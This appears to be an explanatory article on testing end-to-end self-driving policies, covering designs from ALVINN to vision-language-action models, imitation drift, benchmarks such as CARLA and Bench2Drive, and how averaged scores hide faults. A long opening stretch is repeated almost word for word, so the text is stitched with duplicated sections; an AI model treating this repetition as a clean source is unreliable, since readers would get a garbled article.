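# Testing End-to-End Driving Policies and Finding Faults That Average Scores Hide

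## What is an end-to-end driving policy, and what can a tester observe?

An end-to-end driving policy is a machine-learning system that takes in sensor data, usually camera video, and outputs either a path for the car to follow or commands for steering and speed. Developers train it as a whole on the driving task. These policies now drive customers' cars on public roads, mostly with a human supervising. The older approach, a modular system, has separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, and engineers can build and check each part on its own. Testers of an end-to-end policy can't look for faults in many of the places they could in a modular system.

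The number of places where a tester can observe the system depends on its design, because the term "end-to-end" now covers a wider range of designs. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count a system as end-to-end if it learns the mapping from inputs to driving outputs with a driving action or plan as the final objective. This definition allows intermediate outputs, which are readable results, such as a list of detected vehicles, that the system produces before the driving decision. A policy is monolithic only if it exposes no intermediate outputs.

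### One stopped car, two systems

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and another car is standing still in its lane, 60 metres ahead.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the modular pipeline that would traditionally handle this. Sensors collect raw data, and a localisation layer works out where the self-driving car is on a map. The perception module turns the sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Here, the list should contain a car 60 metres ahead with a speed of zero. The prediction module forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds, the planning module plans a path that slows down in time, and the control layer converts the path into brake pressure.

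If the system hits the stopped car anyway, a tester can open the log. Did the system detect the car? If the object list has no entry for it, perception failed. Did it find the lane? Perhaps the entry exists but places the car one lane over. Did it choose to brake? Perhaps everything upstream was right and the planner still drew a path through the obstacle. The tester can also put these questions without any crash, by giving the perception module thousands of labelled images, or by handing the planner a made-up object list with no camera involved. (Whether all this makes the complete system easier to verify is a separate dispute, since parts that pass alone can fail together.)

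A monolithic policy takes in video and outputs a path. The tester can still answer the question about braking by checking whether the path slows down, but can't directly answer the other two questions. A missed detection, a misplaced lane and a bad decision all produce the same evidence, a path that runs through the stopped car. Success is nearly as hard to interpret, because the path may slow for the car or for a red light behind it that accompanies most stopped cars in the training data.

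### Designs from ALVINN to written reasoning

The early systems were monolithic. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built a small neural network that steered a van. As he explained in *ALVINN*, the network took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarse image from a laser range finder, and its output units represented 45 different turn curvatures. It had no brake output, and Pomerleau mentioned stopping for obstacles only as a possible extension. When he replaced the range image with a constant one that showed no obstacles, he noticed no decline in the driving. The network was receiving data from a sensor that could have registered a stopped car, but its driving on that road did not depend on that data, and ordinary test runs would not have revealed this.

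NVIDIA's 2016 system had a similar design but far more data and computing power. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network of about 250,000 parameters to turn one front camera image into one number, the inverse of the turning radius. Again, the network did not control the brake. They designed the early layers to extract features and the last three to act as a controller, but noted that end-to-end training does not cleanly separate the two jobs. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), which calls the system PilotNet, repeats the point. When Bojarski and colleagues displayed the activity of the first layers, the outline of an unpaved road showed up clearly, although nobody had labelled road edges for the network. This is encouraging, but a person has to interpret the picture, and it does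 not establish whether the network found the lane.

Later designs restored readable outputs. UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, is a single network with components that track objects, map lanes, forecast motion and predict which patches of ground will be occupied, followed by a planner. For the stopped car, a tester can read a tracked object, a lane, a forecast and a grid of occupied cells. However, the planner works from internal feature vectors and directly from the network's bird's-eye-view features of the scene, not from the list of objects the tester reads. The planner can therefore slow for the stopped car when the list omits it, or fail to slow when the list includes it.

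UniAD's occupancy forecast also affects the path more directly. During driving, a final step adjusts the planner's proposed path by minimising a function with two terms. One grows as the path moves away from the proposal, and the other grows as the path approaches cells that the forecast marks as occupied. If the forecast leaves out the stopped car, this step no longer moves the path away from it. VAD, a related design, represents lanes, road users and paths as compact vectors instead of dense grids.

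A tester should also check whether the policy still produces the readable outputs once it is deployed in the car. Guan and colleagues distinguish outputs that developers use only in training, to help the network learn, from those that remain visible while the policy drives. A paper may report excellent vehicle detection for a policy whose deployed version no longer has a detector to query.

The most recent family is the vision-language-action model, which builds on a large network pre-trained on images and text. Some of these models also write out their reasoning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes video from several cameras and the car's recent motion, generates a short text linking the scene to a driving decision, and then produces a path covering about six seconds. The text is another output of the network, so a tester can't assume it records how the network chose the path. *Measuring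 the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found that a stated left or right manoeuvre did not reliably predict which way the path went, and that results differed sharply between models.

For the stopped car, then, a tester has the following to read:

| Design | Did it detect the car? | Did it find the lane? | Did it choose to brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
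| Modular system | Object list | Lane and map position | Planned speed |
| PilotNet | No output | No output | No output; steering only |
| UniAD | Tracked objects, occupancy grid | Map of lanes and dividers | Spacing of points on the path |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Only if the text mentions it | Only if the text mentions it | Speed along the path |

### What was on the road in 2026

Pure camera-to-steering networks are obsolete. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the commercial shift to end-to-end driving to version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, in which one neural network running from camera to actuation replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. By their account, version 14 was driving customers' cars in the United States, Canada and South Korea by early 2026, with the driver supervising. *Tesla FSD v14 vs Xpeng VLA 2.0* (2026), from the enthusiast site Tesla Mag, reports that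 the Chinese carmaker XPeng deployed a vision-language-action system in March 2026. Despite its name, that system reportedly skips the language step and goes from vision to action through internal codes, which presumably leaves no reasoning text to read.

Lambert (2026), in *XPeng shops its self-driving tech to automakers*, reported that XPeng wanted to license its system to more carmakers after Volkswagen. Vimal (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz, Wayve agree production deal for AI driving system*, reported an agreement to put the British company Wayve's driving system in future Mercedes cars.

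Mercedes also works with NVIDIA on a mixed design. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an end-to-end policy running beside a classical rule-based stack, with an evaluator that switches to the classical stack when its confidence in the policy drops. At a Japanese industry summit in September 2026, NVIDIA described an arbitration layer that compares the paths from both stacks in real time and selects one, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). The system to test is therefore the policy, the classical stack and the arbiter together. NVIDIA also compresses its Alpamayo 2 Super model from 34 billion parameters to roughly 2 billion for use on board, so results for the large model may not carry over to the compressed one.

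Outsiders can't easily tell which of these products are monolithic. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that the leading models now predict readable outputs such as three-dimensional occupancy. Tesla's cars show the driver a picture of the surroundings, but that doesn't establish that the car's path depends on the picture.

### Learning by imitation, and drifting

Most of these policies begin by copying human drivers, a method called imitation learning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write it as an ordinary supervised learning problem. Take N recorded moments, each pairing an observation *o* with what the expert did, *y*. Training searches for the policy π that minimises

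(1/N) Σ L(*y*, π(*o*)),

where L measures how far the policy's output is from the expert's. This is an average over situations that human drivers got into. Nothing in the formula concerns where the car ends up after it has followed the policy's output instead.

That omission causes trouble quickly. A car travelling at 72 km/h with its heading off by one degree drifts about 35 centimetres sideways every second, so after three seconds it is a metre out of place. Competent drivers rarely let this happen, so the recordings hold few examples of how to recover. The policy's output there is more or less a guess, and a bad guess takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings, so the errors compound. The same problem affects braking in the stopped-car example. A policy that starts braking one second late at 50 km/h is 14 metres closer to the stopped car than the drivers it learned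 from, and it may have no example of braking as hard as it now needs to.

Pomerleau had already warned in 1989 that a network must learn to recover from mistakes as well as to drive accurately. Bojarski and colleagues created the missing examples of recovery. They took images from cameras mounted to the left and right, warped them to simulate further shifts and rotations, and paired each with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position in two seconds. The warping assumed that everything below the horizon was flat ground, which distorts other cars, poles and buildings. They judged that this distortion did little harm to the training, but they were training the network only to follow lanes.

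A more general remedy is Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, which *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) traces to Ross and colleagues in 2011. The policy drives, an expert labels the situations it reached with the right action, and the developers retrain it on those labels and repeat. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real road it requires an expert to provide labels while an unfinished policy is driving. Yang and colleagues survey newer methods that developers apply after imitation, including rewards for safe and comfortable driving and comparisons between better and worse paths. These methods can reduce drift, but the tester still has to check whether they did.

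### Tests on recordings and tests that drive

An open-loop test runs the policy on recorded driving. At each recorded moment, the tester compares the policy's output with what the human did, or checks it for collisions, but the output doesn't change the recording. In the recording of our stopped car, the human brakes. A policy that fails to brake scores poorly on that frame, but the next frame still comes from a car that is slowing down, so the tester never sees what the error would have led to. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in a simulator or on a road, and its output determines what its sensors receive next, so a policy that doesn't brake reaches the stopped car.

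Some tests close the loop only partly. Bojarski and colleagues replayed recorded video and shifted each frame to match where the network's steering would have put the car. Whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a human intervention, charged six seconds for it, and reset the position. They scored the result as

autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 seconds / elapsed seconds) × 100,

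so that ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%. This does catch drift in steering. It cannot catch a failure to stop, because only sideways error counts as an intervention: a network with no brake could score 100% on a recording in which the human driver braked for a stopped car.

Four public resources come up constantly in this field:

- nuScenes is a collection of real recorded driving with camera, radar and laser data, maps and labels, which researchers have used heavily for open-loop tests of planning.
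- CARLA is a driving simulator in which a policy follows routes in closed loop among simulated traffic.
- Bench2Drive supplies standard training data and a set of closed-loop CARLA tests covering several driving abilities.
- NAVSIM takes real sensor recordings and scores the policy's planned path in a simulation where the other road users do not react to it.

All of them have weaknesses that a score alone does not reveal, and later audits found some serious ones.

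### How far inside the tester can look

Software testers distinguish three levels of access to a system. Black-box testers see only the inputs and outputs, white-box testers see all the internals, and grey-box testers see some of the internals. For an end-to-end policy, grey-box testing might mean reading the activity of a middle layer during a simulated drive, or estimating how much each input feature contributed to the output.

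Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed people in the field about their testing practices. Of the 100 respondents, 20 worked on end-to-end systems. Of those 20, 13 (65%) used black-box methods, 10 (50%) used grey-box methods, and none reported white-box testing. Respondents could pick more than one method.

The survey is weak evidence about practice inside Tesla or XPeng, because the numbers are small and three quarters of the 20 worked at research institutes. The 20 also weren't a random sample, since Liao and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and emails to contributors on the code-sharing site GitHub. Even if they had been, a count of zero would be compatible with a true share of up to about 14%.

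The zero is still believable, but I put less weight than Liao and colleagues do on their first explanation, that testers cannot access the internals.

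## What is an end-to-end driving policy, and what can a tester observe?

An end-to-end driving policy is a machine-learning system that turns sensor data, usually camera video, into either a path for the car to follow or steering and speed commands. Developers train it as a whole on the driving task itself. The older, modular approach divides the work among separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, which engineers can build and check individually. End-to-end policies lack many of the places where testers used to look for faults, and they now drive customers' cars on public roads, mostly with a human supervising.

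The number of places where a tester can observe a policy depends on its design, because the term "end-to-end" has broadened. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count a system as end-to-end if it learns the mapping from inputs to driving outputs with a driving action or plan as the final objective. That definition allows intermediate outputs, which are readable results, such as a list of detected vehicles, that the system produces before the driving decision. A policy is monolithic only if it exposes no intermediate outputs.

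### One stopped car, two systems

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and another car is standing still in its lane, 60 metres ahead.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the modular pipeline traditionally used for this. Sensors collect raw data, and a localisation layer works out where the car is on a map. The perception module turns the sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, which here should include a car 60 metres ahead with a speed of zero. The prediction module forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds. The planning module then plans a path that slows down in time, and the control layer converts that path into brake pressure.

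If the system hits the stopped car anyway, a tester can open the log. Did the system detect the car? If the object list has no entry for it, perception failed. Did it find the lane? Perhaps the entry exists but places the car one lane over. Did it choose to brake? Perhaps everything upstream was right and the planner still drew a path through the obstacle. The tester can also put these questions without any crash, by giving the perception module thousands of labelled images, or by handing the planner a made-up object list with no camera involved. (Whether all this makes the complete system easier to verify is a separate dispute, since parts that pass alone can fail together.)

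A monolithic policy takes in video and outputs a path. The tester can check whether the path slows for a stopped car, but can't directly check whether the policy detected the car or located the lane correctly. A missed detection, a misplaced lane and a bad decision can all produce the same path through the stopped car. A path that does slow down is nearly as hard to interpret. The policy may be responding to the car, or to a red light behind it, because most stopped cars in the training data appear with red lights.

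### Designs from ALVINN to written reasoning

The early systems were monolithic. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built a small neural network that steered a van. It took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarse image from a laser range finder, and its output units stood for 45 curvatures of turn. It had no brake output, and *ALVINN*, Pomerleau's paper on the system, mentioned stopping for obstacles only as a possible extension. When Pomerleau replaced the range image with a constant one that showed no obstacles, he noticed no degradation in the driving. So the network was receiving data from a sensor that could have registered a stopped car, but the driving did not depend on that data, and ordinary test runs would not have revealed this.

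NVIDIA's 2016 system had far more data and computing power than its predecessor but much the same design. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network of about 250,000 parameters to turn one front camera image into one number, the inverse of the turning radius. Again, the network did not control the brake. They designed the early layers to extract features and the last three to act as a controller, but noted that end-to-end training leaves no clear boundary between the two. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), which calls the system PilotNet, makes the same point. When Bojarski and colleagues displayed the activity of the first layers, the outline of an unpaved road was clearly visible, although nobody had labelled road edges for the network. This is encouraging, but a person has to interpret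 the image, and it is not enough to establish whether the network found the lane.

Later designs put readable outputs back in. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, a single network with components that track objects, map lanes, forecast motion and predict which areas of ground will be occupied, followed by a planner. For the stopped car, a tester can read a tracked object, a lane, a forecast and a grid of occupied cells. But the planner works from internal feature vectors and the network's bird's-eye-view features of the scene, not from the printed list of objects. It can therefore slow for the stopped car even if the car is missing from the list, or fail to slow even though the car is listed.

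UniAD's occupancy forecast affects the path more directly. During driving, a final step adjusts the planner's proposed path by minimising an objective with two terms. One term grows as the path moves away from the proposal, and the other grows as the path approaches cells that the forecast marks as full. If the forecast leaves out the stopped car, this step no longer moves the path away from it. VAD, a related design, represents lanes, road users and paths as compact vectors instead of dense grids.

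A tester should also check whether the readable outputs still exist in the deployed car. Guan and colleagues distinguish outputs that developers use only to help train the network from those that remain visible while the car drives. A paper may report excellent vehicle detection for a policy whose deployed version no longer includes the detector.

The most recent family is the vision-language-action model, which builds on a large network pre-trained on images and text. Some of these models also produce written reasoning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes video from several cameras and the car's recent motion, generates a short text linking the scene to a driving decision, and then produces a path covering about six seconds. A tester cannot assume that this text is a log of how the model chose the path, because the text is itself an output of the network. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action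 Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found that a stated left or right manoeuvre did not reliably predict which way the path went, with sharp differences between models.

For the stopped car, then, a tester has the following to read:

| Design | Did it detect the car? | Did it find the lane? | Did it choose to brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system | Object list | Lane and map position | Planned speed |
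| PilotNet | No output | No output | No output; steering only |
| UniAD | Tracked objects, occupancy grid | Map of lanes and dividers | Spacing of points on the path |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Only if the text mentions it | Only if the text mentions it | Speed along the path |

### What was on the road in 2026

Pure camera-to-steering networks are an earlier design. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the commercial shift to end-to-end driving to version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one neural network running from camera to actuation. They report that by early 2026, version 14 was driving customers' cars in the United States, Canada and South Korea, with the driver supervising. *Tesla FSD v14 vs Xpeng VLA 2.0* (2026), an article on the enthusiast site Tesla Mag, says that the Chinese carmaker XPeng deployed a vision-language-action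 system in March 2026. Despite its name, that system reportedly skips the language step and goes from vision to action through internal codes, which presumably leaves no reasoning text to read.

*XPeng shops its self-driving tech to automakers* (Lambert, 2026) reported that XPeng wanted to license its system to more carmakers after Volkswagen. *Mercedes-Benz, Wayve agree production deal for AI driving system* (Vimal, 2026) reported an agreement to put the British company Wayve's driving system into future Mercedes cars.

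Mercedes also works with NVIDIA, on a mixed design. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an end-to-end policy running beside a classical rule-based stack, with an evaluator that switches to the classical stack when confidence in the policy's output drops. At a Japanese industry summit in September 2026, NVIDIA described an arbitration layer that compares the paths from both stacks in real time and selects one, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). The system to test is therefore the policy, the classical stack and the arbiter together. NVIDIA also compresses its Alpamayo 2 Super model from 34 billion parameters to roughly 2 billion for use in the car, so results for the large model may not hold for the compressed one.

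Outsiders can't easily tell which of these products are monolithic. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that the leading models now predict readable outputs such as three-dimensional occupancy. Tesla's cars show the driver a picture of the surroundings, but that doesn't establish that the car's path depends on the picture.

### Learning by imitation, and drifting

Most of these policies begin with imitation learning, that is, by copying human drivers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write it as an ordinary supervised learning problem. Take N recorded moments, each pairing an observation *o* with what the expert did, *y*. Training searches for the policy π that minimises

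(1/N) Σ L(*y*, π(*o*)),

where L measures how far the policy's output is from the expert's. This is an average over situations that human drivers got into. Nothing in the formula concerns where the car ends up after it has followed the policy's output instead.

That omission causes problems within seconds. A car travelling at 72 km/h with a heading error of one degree drifts sideways by about 35 centimetres every second, or about a metre in three seconds. Competent drivers rarely let this happen, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The policy's output is then close to a guess, and a bad guess takes the car into a situation even less like the recordings, so the errors compound. The same problem can occur when braking for the stopped car. A policy that starts braking one second late at 50 km/h is 14 metres closer to the obstacle than the drivers it learned from, and its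 training data may contain no example of braking as hard as it now needs to.

Pomerleau had warned in 1989 that a network must learn to recover from mistakes as well as to drive accurately. Bojarski and colleagues created the missing recovery examples by taking images from cameras mounted to the left and right, warping them to imitate further shifts and rotations, and pairing each with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position in two seconds. They treated everything below the horizon as flat ground when warping the images, which distorts other cars, poles and buildings. They judged that this did little harm to the training, though they were training the network only to follow lanes.

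A more general remedy is Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, which *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) traces to Ross and colleagues in 2011. The policy drives, an expert labels the situations it reached with the right action, and the developers retrain the policy on those labels and repeat the process. This is easier in a simulator than on a real road, where it requires an expert while an unfinished policy is driving. Yang and colleagues survey newer methods that developers apply after imitation, including rewards for safe and comfortable driving and comparisons between better and worse paths. These methods can reduce drift, but the tester still has to check whether they did.

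### Tests on recordings and tests that drive

An open-loop test runs the policy on recorded driving. At each recorded moment, the tester compares the policy's output with what the human did, or checks it for collisions, but the output doesn't change the recording. In a recording of the stopped car, the human brakes. A policy that fails to brake scores poorly on that frame, but the next frame still comes from a car that is slowing down, so the error doesn't affect what the policy receives next. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in a simulator or on a road, and its output determines what its sensors receive next, so a policy that doesn't brake reaches the stopped car.

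Some tests close the loop only partly. Bojarski and colleagues replayed recorded video and shifted each frame to match where the network's steering would have put the car. Whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a human intervention and reset the position. They charged six seconds for each intervention and scored the result as

autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 seconds / elapsed seconds) × 100,

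so that ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%. This does catch drift in steering. It cannot catch a failure to stop, because only sideways error counts as an intervention: a network with no brake could score 100% on a recording in which the human driver braked for a stopped car.

Four public resources come up constantly in this field:

- nuScenes is a collection of real recorded driving with camera, radar and laser data, maps and labels, which researchers have used heavily for open-loop tests of planning.
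- CARLA is a driving simulator in which a policy follows routes in closed loop among simulated traffic.
- Bench2Drive supplies standard training data and a set of closed-loop CARLA tests covering several driving abilities.
- NAVSIM takes real sensor recordings and scores the policy's planned path in a simulation where the other road users do not react to it.

All of them have weaknesses that a score alone does not reveal, and later audits found some serious ones.

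### How far inside the tester can look

Software testers distinguish three degrees of access to a system. In black-box testing they see only its inputs and outputs, in grey-box testing they also see some of its internals, and in white-box testing they see all of its internals. A grey-box tester of an end-to-end policy might read the activity of a middle layer during a simulated drive, or estimate how much each input feature contributed to the output.

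In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in the field about their testing practices. Twenty worked on end-to-end systems. Of those, 13 (65%) used black-box methods and 10 (50%) used grey-box methods (they could pick more than one), and none reported white-box testing.

The survey is weak evidence about practice inside Tesla or XPeng, because the numbers are small and three quarters of the 20 worked at research institutes. The 20 were also not a random sample, since Liao and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and emails to GitHub contributors. Even in a random sample of that size, a count of zero would be compatible with a true share of up to about 14%.

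The count of zero is still believable, but lack of access, which Liao and colleagues offer as a reason, can't fully explain it. Anyone can download UniAD's code and trained model and inspect every number in it. Testers still lack a way to read those numbers as steps in a driving decision, and Liao and colleagues call white-box testing of neural networks an open challenge.

Black-box testing is also common for modular systems. About 90% of the respondents who tested complete modular systems used it, as did 60% of those who tested single modules. A black-box test of a perception module can show whether the module detected a car, because its output is a set of detections. The same test of a monolithic policy produces only a path, which doesn't directly show whether the policy detected the car.

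## How can a good average score hide a fault?

Testers who see only what the car does usually summarise thousands of drives in one number, called an aggregate metric, such as failures per million kilometres or a mean benchmark score. This number can improve while the car becomes far more dangerous in one kind of situation.

### The arithmetic of a rare slice

A slice is a subset of situations that share a feature, such as low sun or a stopped emergency vehicle ahead. If the slices don't overlap and together cover all the driving, the overall failure rate R is the sum of each slice's rate *r* times its share of the distance *w*:

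R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The table gives failures per million kilometres for an invented example with two slices. Driving into low sun makes up 0.1% of the distance, and ordinary driving makes up the rest.

| | Ordinary driving (99.9%) | Low sun (0.1%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 20 | 100 | 20.1 |
| Version 2 | 10 | 5,000 | 15.0 |

From version 1 to version 2, the overall failure rate falls by a quarter, but the rate when driving into low sun becomes 50 times higher, rising from one failure every 10,000 km to one every 200 km. The low-sun rate could reach about one failure every 100 km, a hundred times its original value, before the overall rate became worse than version 1's.

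Version 2 fails less often in total, so it is still the better product if all failures do equal harm and the mix of driving stays the same. But the mix can easily change, for instance when a carmaker starts selling in a country further north. Once low sun makes up slightly more than 0.2% of the distance, version 2 fails more often overall. At 1%, it fails 59.9 times per million kilometres, compared with 20.8 for version 1.

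Averaging over situations can hide a fault, and so can combining several kinds of behaviour into one score, because more progress can then make up for a collision. An error inside the system may also leave the score unchanged because another error cancels it or a later stage corrects it.

### Benchmark averages

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, tested TransFuser++ (TF++), an end-to-end policy that drives from camera and laser data, on the 220 short routes of Bench2Drive. It drove 67% of them without a fault, about double the 33% of the next best policy. On the routes that test giving way, though, TF++ scored 40% and the next best policy 50%. Every score in that category is a multiple of ten, which suggests it has about ten routes, so the gap may be a single route. But Zimmerlin and colleagues do identify a real weakness in giving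 way. They explain that TF++ fails to yield to emergency vehicles coming from behind because it has no rear camera and can't distinguish an ambulance from any other vehicle by laser alone.

Two policies with nearly equal averages can also differ widely in one slice. On Bench2Drive, TF++ and the vision-language-action model SimLingo have driving scores of 84.2 and 85.1 out of 100. On 211 simulated routes through road works, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *WZPlanner*, measured 26.1 for TF++ and 59.3 for SimLingo. (They designed the routes alongside a policy of their own, which scored 63 to 64. That is a reason for caution about their own policy's lead, but less so about the gap between the other two.)

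Averages over moments can hide a fault in the same way. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a policy whose planned paths were on average 1.45 and 1.43 metres from the expert's. The 1.45-metre version succeeded on 36% of the Bench2Drive routes, and the 1.43-metre version on 57%. They suspect that the weaker version had memorised visual landmarks, a shortcut that causes disasters in a few situations but barely changes the average distance.

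### How the driving score trades progress against collisions

CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the multiplier for each collision at 0.50 for a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle and 0.65 for a static object. Suppose a parked car blocks the road 40% of the way along. A policy that stops in front of it and stays there scores 40, while one that hits it, pushes past and finishes the route scores 60.

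On long routes the same multiplication made it profitable to stop for no reason. If infractions multiply the penalty factor by *I* for every kilometre driven, the expected score after a fraction *x* of a route of *L* kilometres is roughly

100 · x · I^(xL).

The factor *x* grows steadily while the power shrinks exponentially, so the score can peak long before the end of the route. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated *I* at 0.43 for TF++ on routes of about 10 km, which puts the peak at 11.5% of the route. When they made the car stop after about a kilometre, its mean driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, although it completed only 11% of each route instead of 69%.

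Competitors had worked this out too, and the organisers of the CARLA Leaderboard changed the formula in March 2025 to prevent it. The penalty factor in CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* is

1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where *nⱼ* is the number of infractions of type *j* and the coefficient *cⱼ* is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.6 for a static object. At a constant rate of infractions, driving further now always raises the score. The trade at the parked car hardly changes, though. Stopping still scores 40, and hitting the car and finishing scores 59.

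Researchers often also report success rate, which on Bench2Drive is the share of routes with a perfect driving score. This removes the trade, since any collision makes the route a failure. But as *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out, success rate doesn't account for severity, so clipping a traffic cone counts the same as hitting a pedestrian.

### A corridor closed by parked cars

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby tested this trade directly in *Beyond Infraction Scores* (November 2026). They parked two cars on opposite sides of a simulated road and moved them closer together in steps, from a free corridor of 3.64 metres to none. The test car is 1.84 metres wide. They classed corridors under 2.30 metres as blocked, to allow for mirrors and a safety margin, so four of the 12 widths were blocked. Each of seven driving agents made three runs at every width. Five were learned policies that drive from sensor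 data. The other two were PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives object positions from the simulator, and a rule-based expert.

| Agent | Mean driving score, all widths | Mean driving score, blocked widths | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Runs with contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 67.8 | 52.2 | 0 | 12 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 72.5 | 44.0 | 3 | 6 |
| TF++ | 65.6 | 40.6 | 12 | 0 |
| HiP-AD | 71.5 | 39.2 | 11 | 1 |
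| TFv6 | 64.3 | 39.1 | 12 | 0 |
| Expert | 59.2 | 37.8 | 12 | 0 |
| BridgeDrive | 62.7 | 36.1 | 0 | 12 |

SimLingo hit the blockage in all 12 blocked runs and has the highest average score on them, 52.2. The three agents that always stopped average between 37.8 and 40.6. BridgeDrive also hit the blockage every time but came last with 36.1, so contact does not always lead to a higher score. The number of collisions may explain the difference between SimLingo and BridgeDrive, since under the version 2.0 penalties a finished route scores 60 after one vehicle collision and 36 after two. At every blocked width the expert stopped and BridgeDrive hit the blockage, but their scores differ by only 1.7 points, so a reader who saw only the scores could not tell which of them stops.

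Bulat and colleagues replace the score with two curves, which they call a failure-boundary profile. At each corridor width, the commitment curve gives the agent's chance of trying to drive through, and the competence curve gives its chance of getting through without touching either car. The boundary of each curve is the width at which it crosses one half. TFv6 has its commitment boundary at 2.82 metres and its competence boundary at 2.84, so it mostly attempts widths it can get through cleanly. It is also overcautious, refusing 8 of its 24 runs at passable widths. SimLingo attempts every width, including the fully closed corridor, but passes cleanly only from 3.38 metres. The fault is in the range of widths where an agent still tries to drive through but no longer does so cleanly, and the driving score doesn't show where that range is.

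They also summarise each agent in one number, decision accuracy:

DA = ½ [ Pr(goes and passes cleanly | passable) + Pr(stops | blocked) ]

An agent that always stops scores exactly 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. Bulat and colleagues averaged this score over the corridor and two tests of turning left across oncoming traffic, where the right decision is sometimes to wait for a gap. The expert scored 0.74, and TFv6, the best learned agent, scored 0.60. BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score but the lowest average here, 0.26. Stopping for parked cars did not carry over to waiting for moving ones. TFv6 waited at 6 of the 29 gaps that were too short, and TF++, which had stopped at every blocked corridor, waited at none.

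Decision accuracy is also an average and can hide a fault in the same way. Bulat and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a simulated warehouse robot before and after further training of its whole network. Its decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50. But in one set of aisles, the original robot stopped at a blocked gap in all 15 runs, while the retrained robot drove into the obstacle in all 15. Evaluators therefore need to report the two halves of the formula separately.

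The evidence is limited because it all comes from simulation, with only three runs per agent at each setting. Many of the intervals overlap, including those of the expert (0.67 to 0.81) and TFv6 (0.53 to 0.68). Results can also vary when nothing is changed, as five runs with identical settings produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. What counts as "blocked" depends on the chosen safety margin, although the top two and bottom two agents kept those places when Bulat and colleagues varied the definitions. The expert's driving is an imperfect standard, since in another test it hit a vending machine at the edge of the lane in all 36 runs. Running the seven agents takes about 220 hours on one graphics processor, so adding repetitions would be slow.

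### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

Comparing a policy's scores across slices can mislead, because slices differ in more than one respect. A set of routes with animals on the road may also have darker roads and faster traffic. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, get round this with 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location, traffic and goal, and the second introduces one change. An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian, for example, or a construction site loses its warning sign. The measure, as *BLUE* (2026) writes it out, is

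100 × (M_changed − M_familiar) / M_familiar,

where M is the driving score or the success rate.

For six end-to-end policies and PlanT 2.0, the success rate fell by a relative 22.8% on average, with mean success dropping from about 63% to 48%. The driving score fell by less than 9% on average, presumably because a car that hits something and drives on keeps part of its score.

The 22.8% is also an average over very different kinds of change. Gerstenecker and colleagues broke down the results for the four strongest systems, using the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate. This measure fell by 54% when the situation called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road, and by 34% when the car had to steer around something unfamiliar. It fell by only 7% when the car had to brake for something unfamiliar, and by about 4% when the right response was to ignore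 the change. The worst case was a wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it, where all four systems went from nearly 100 to zero.

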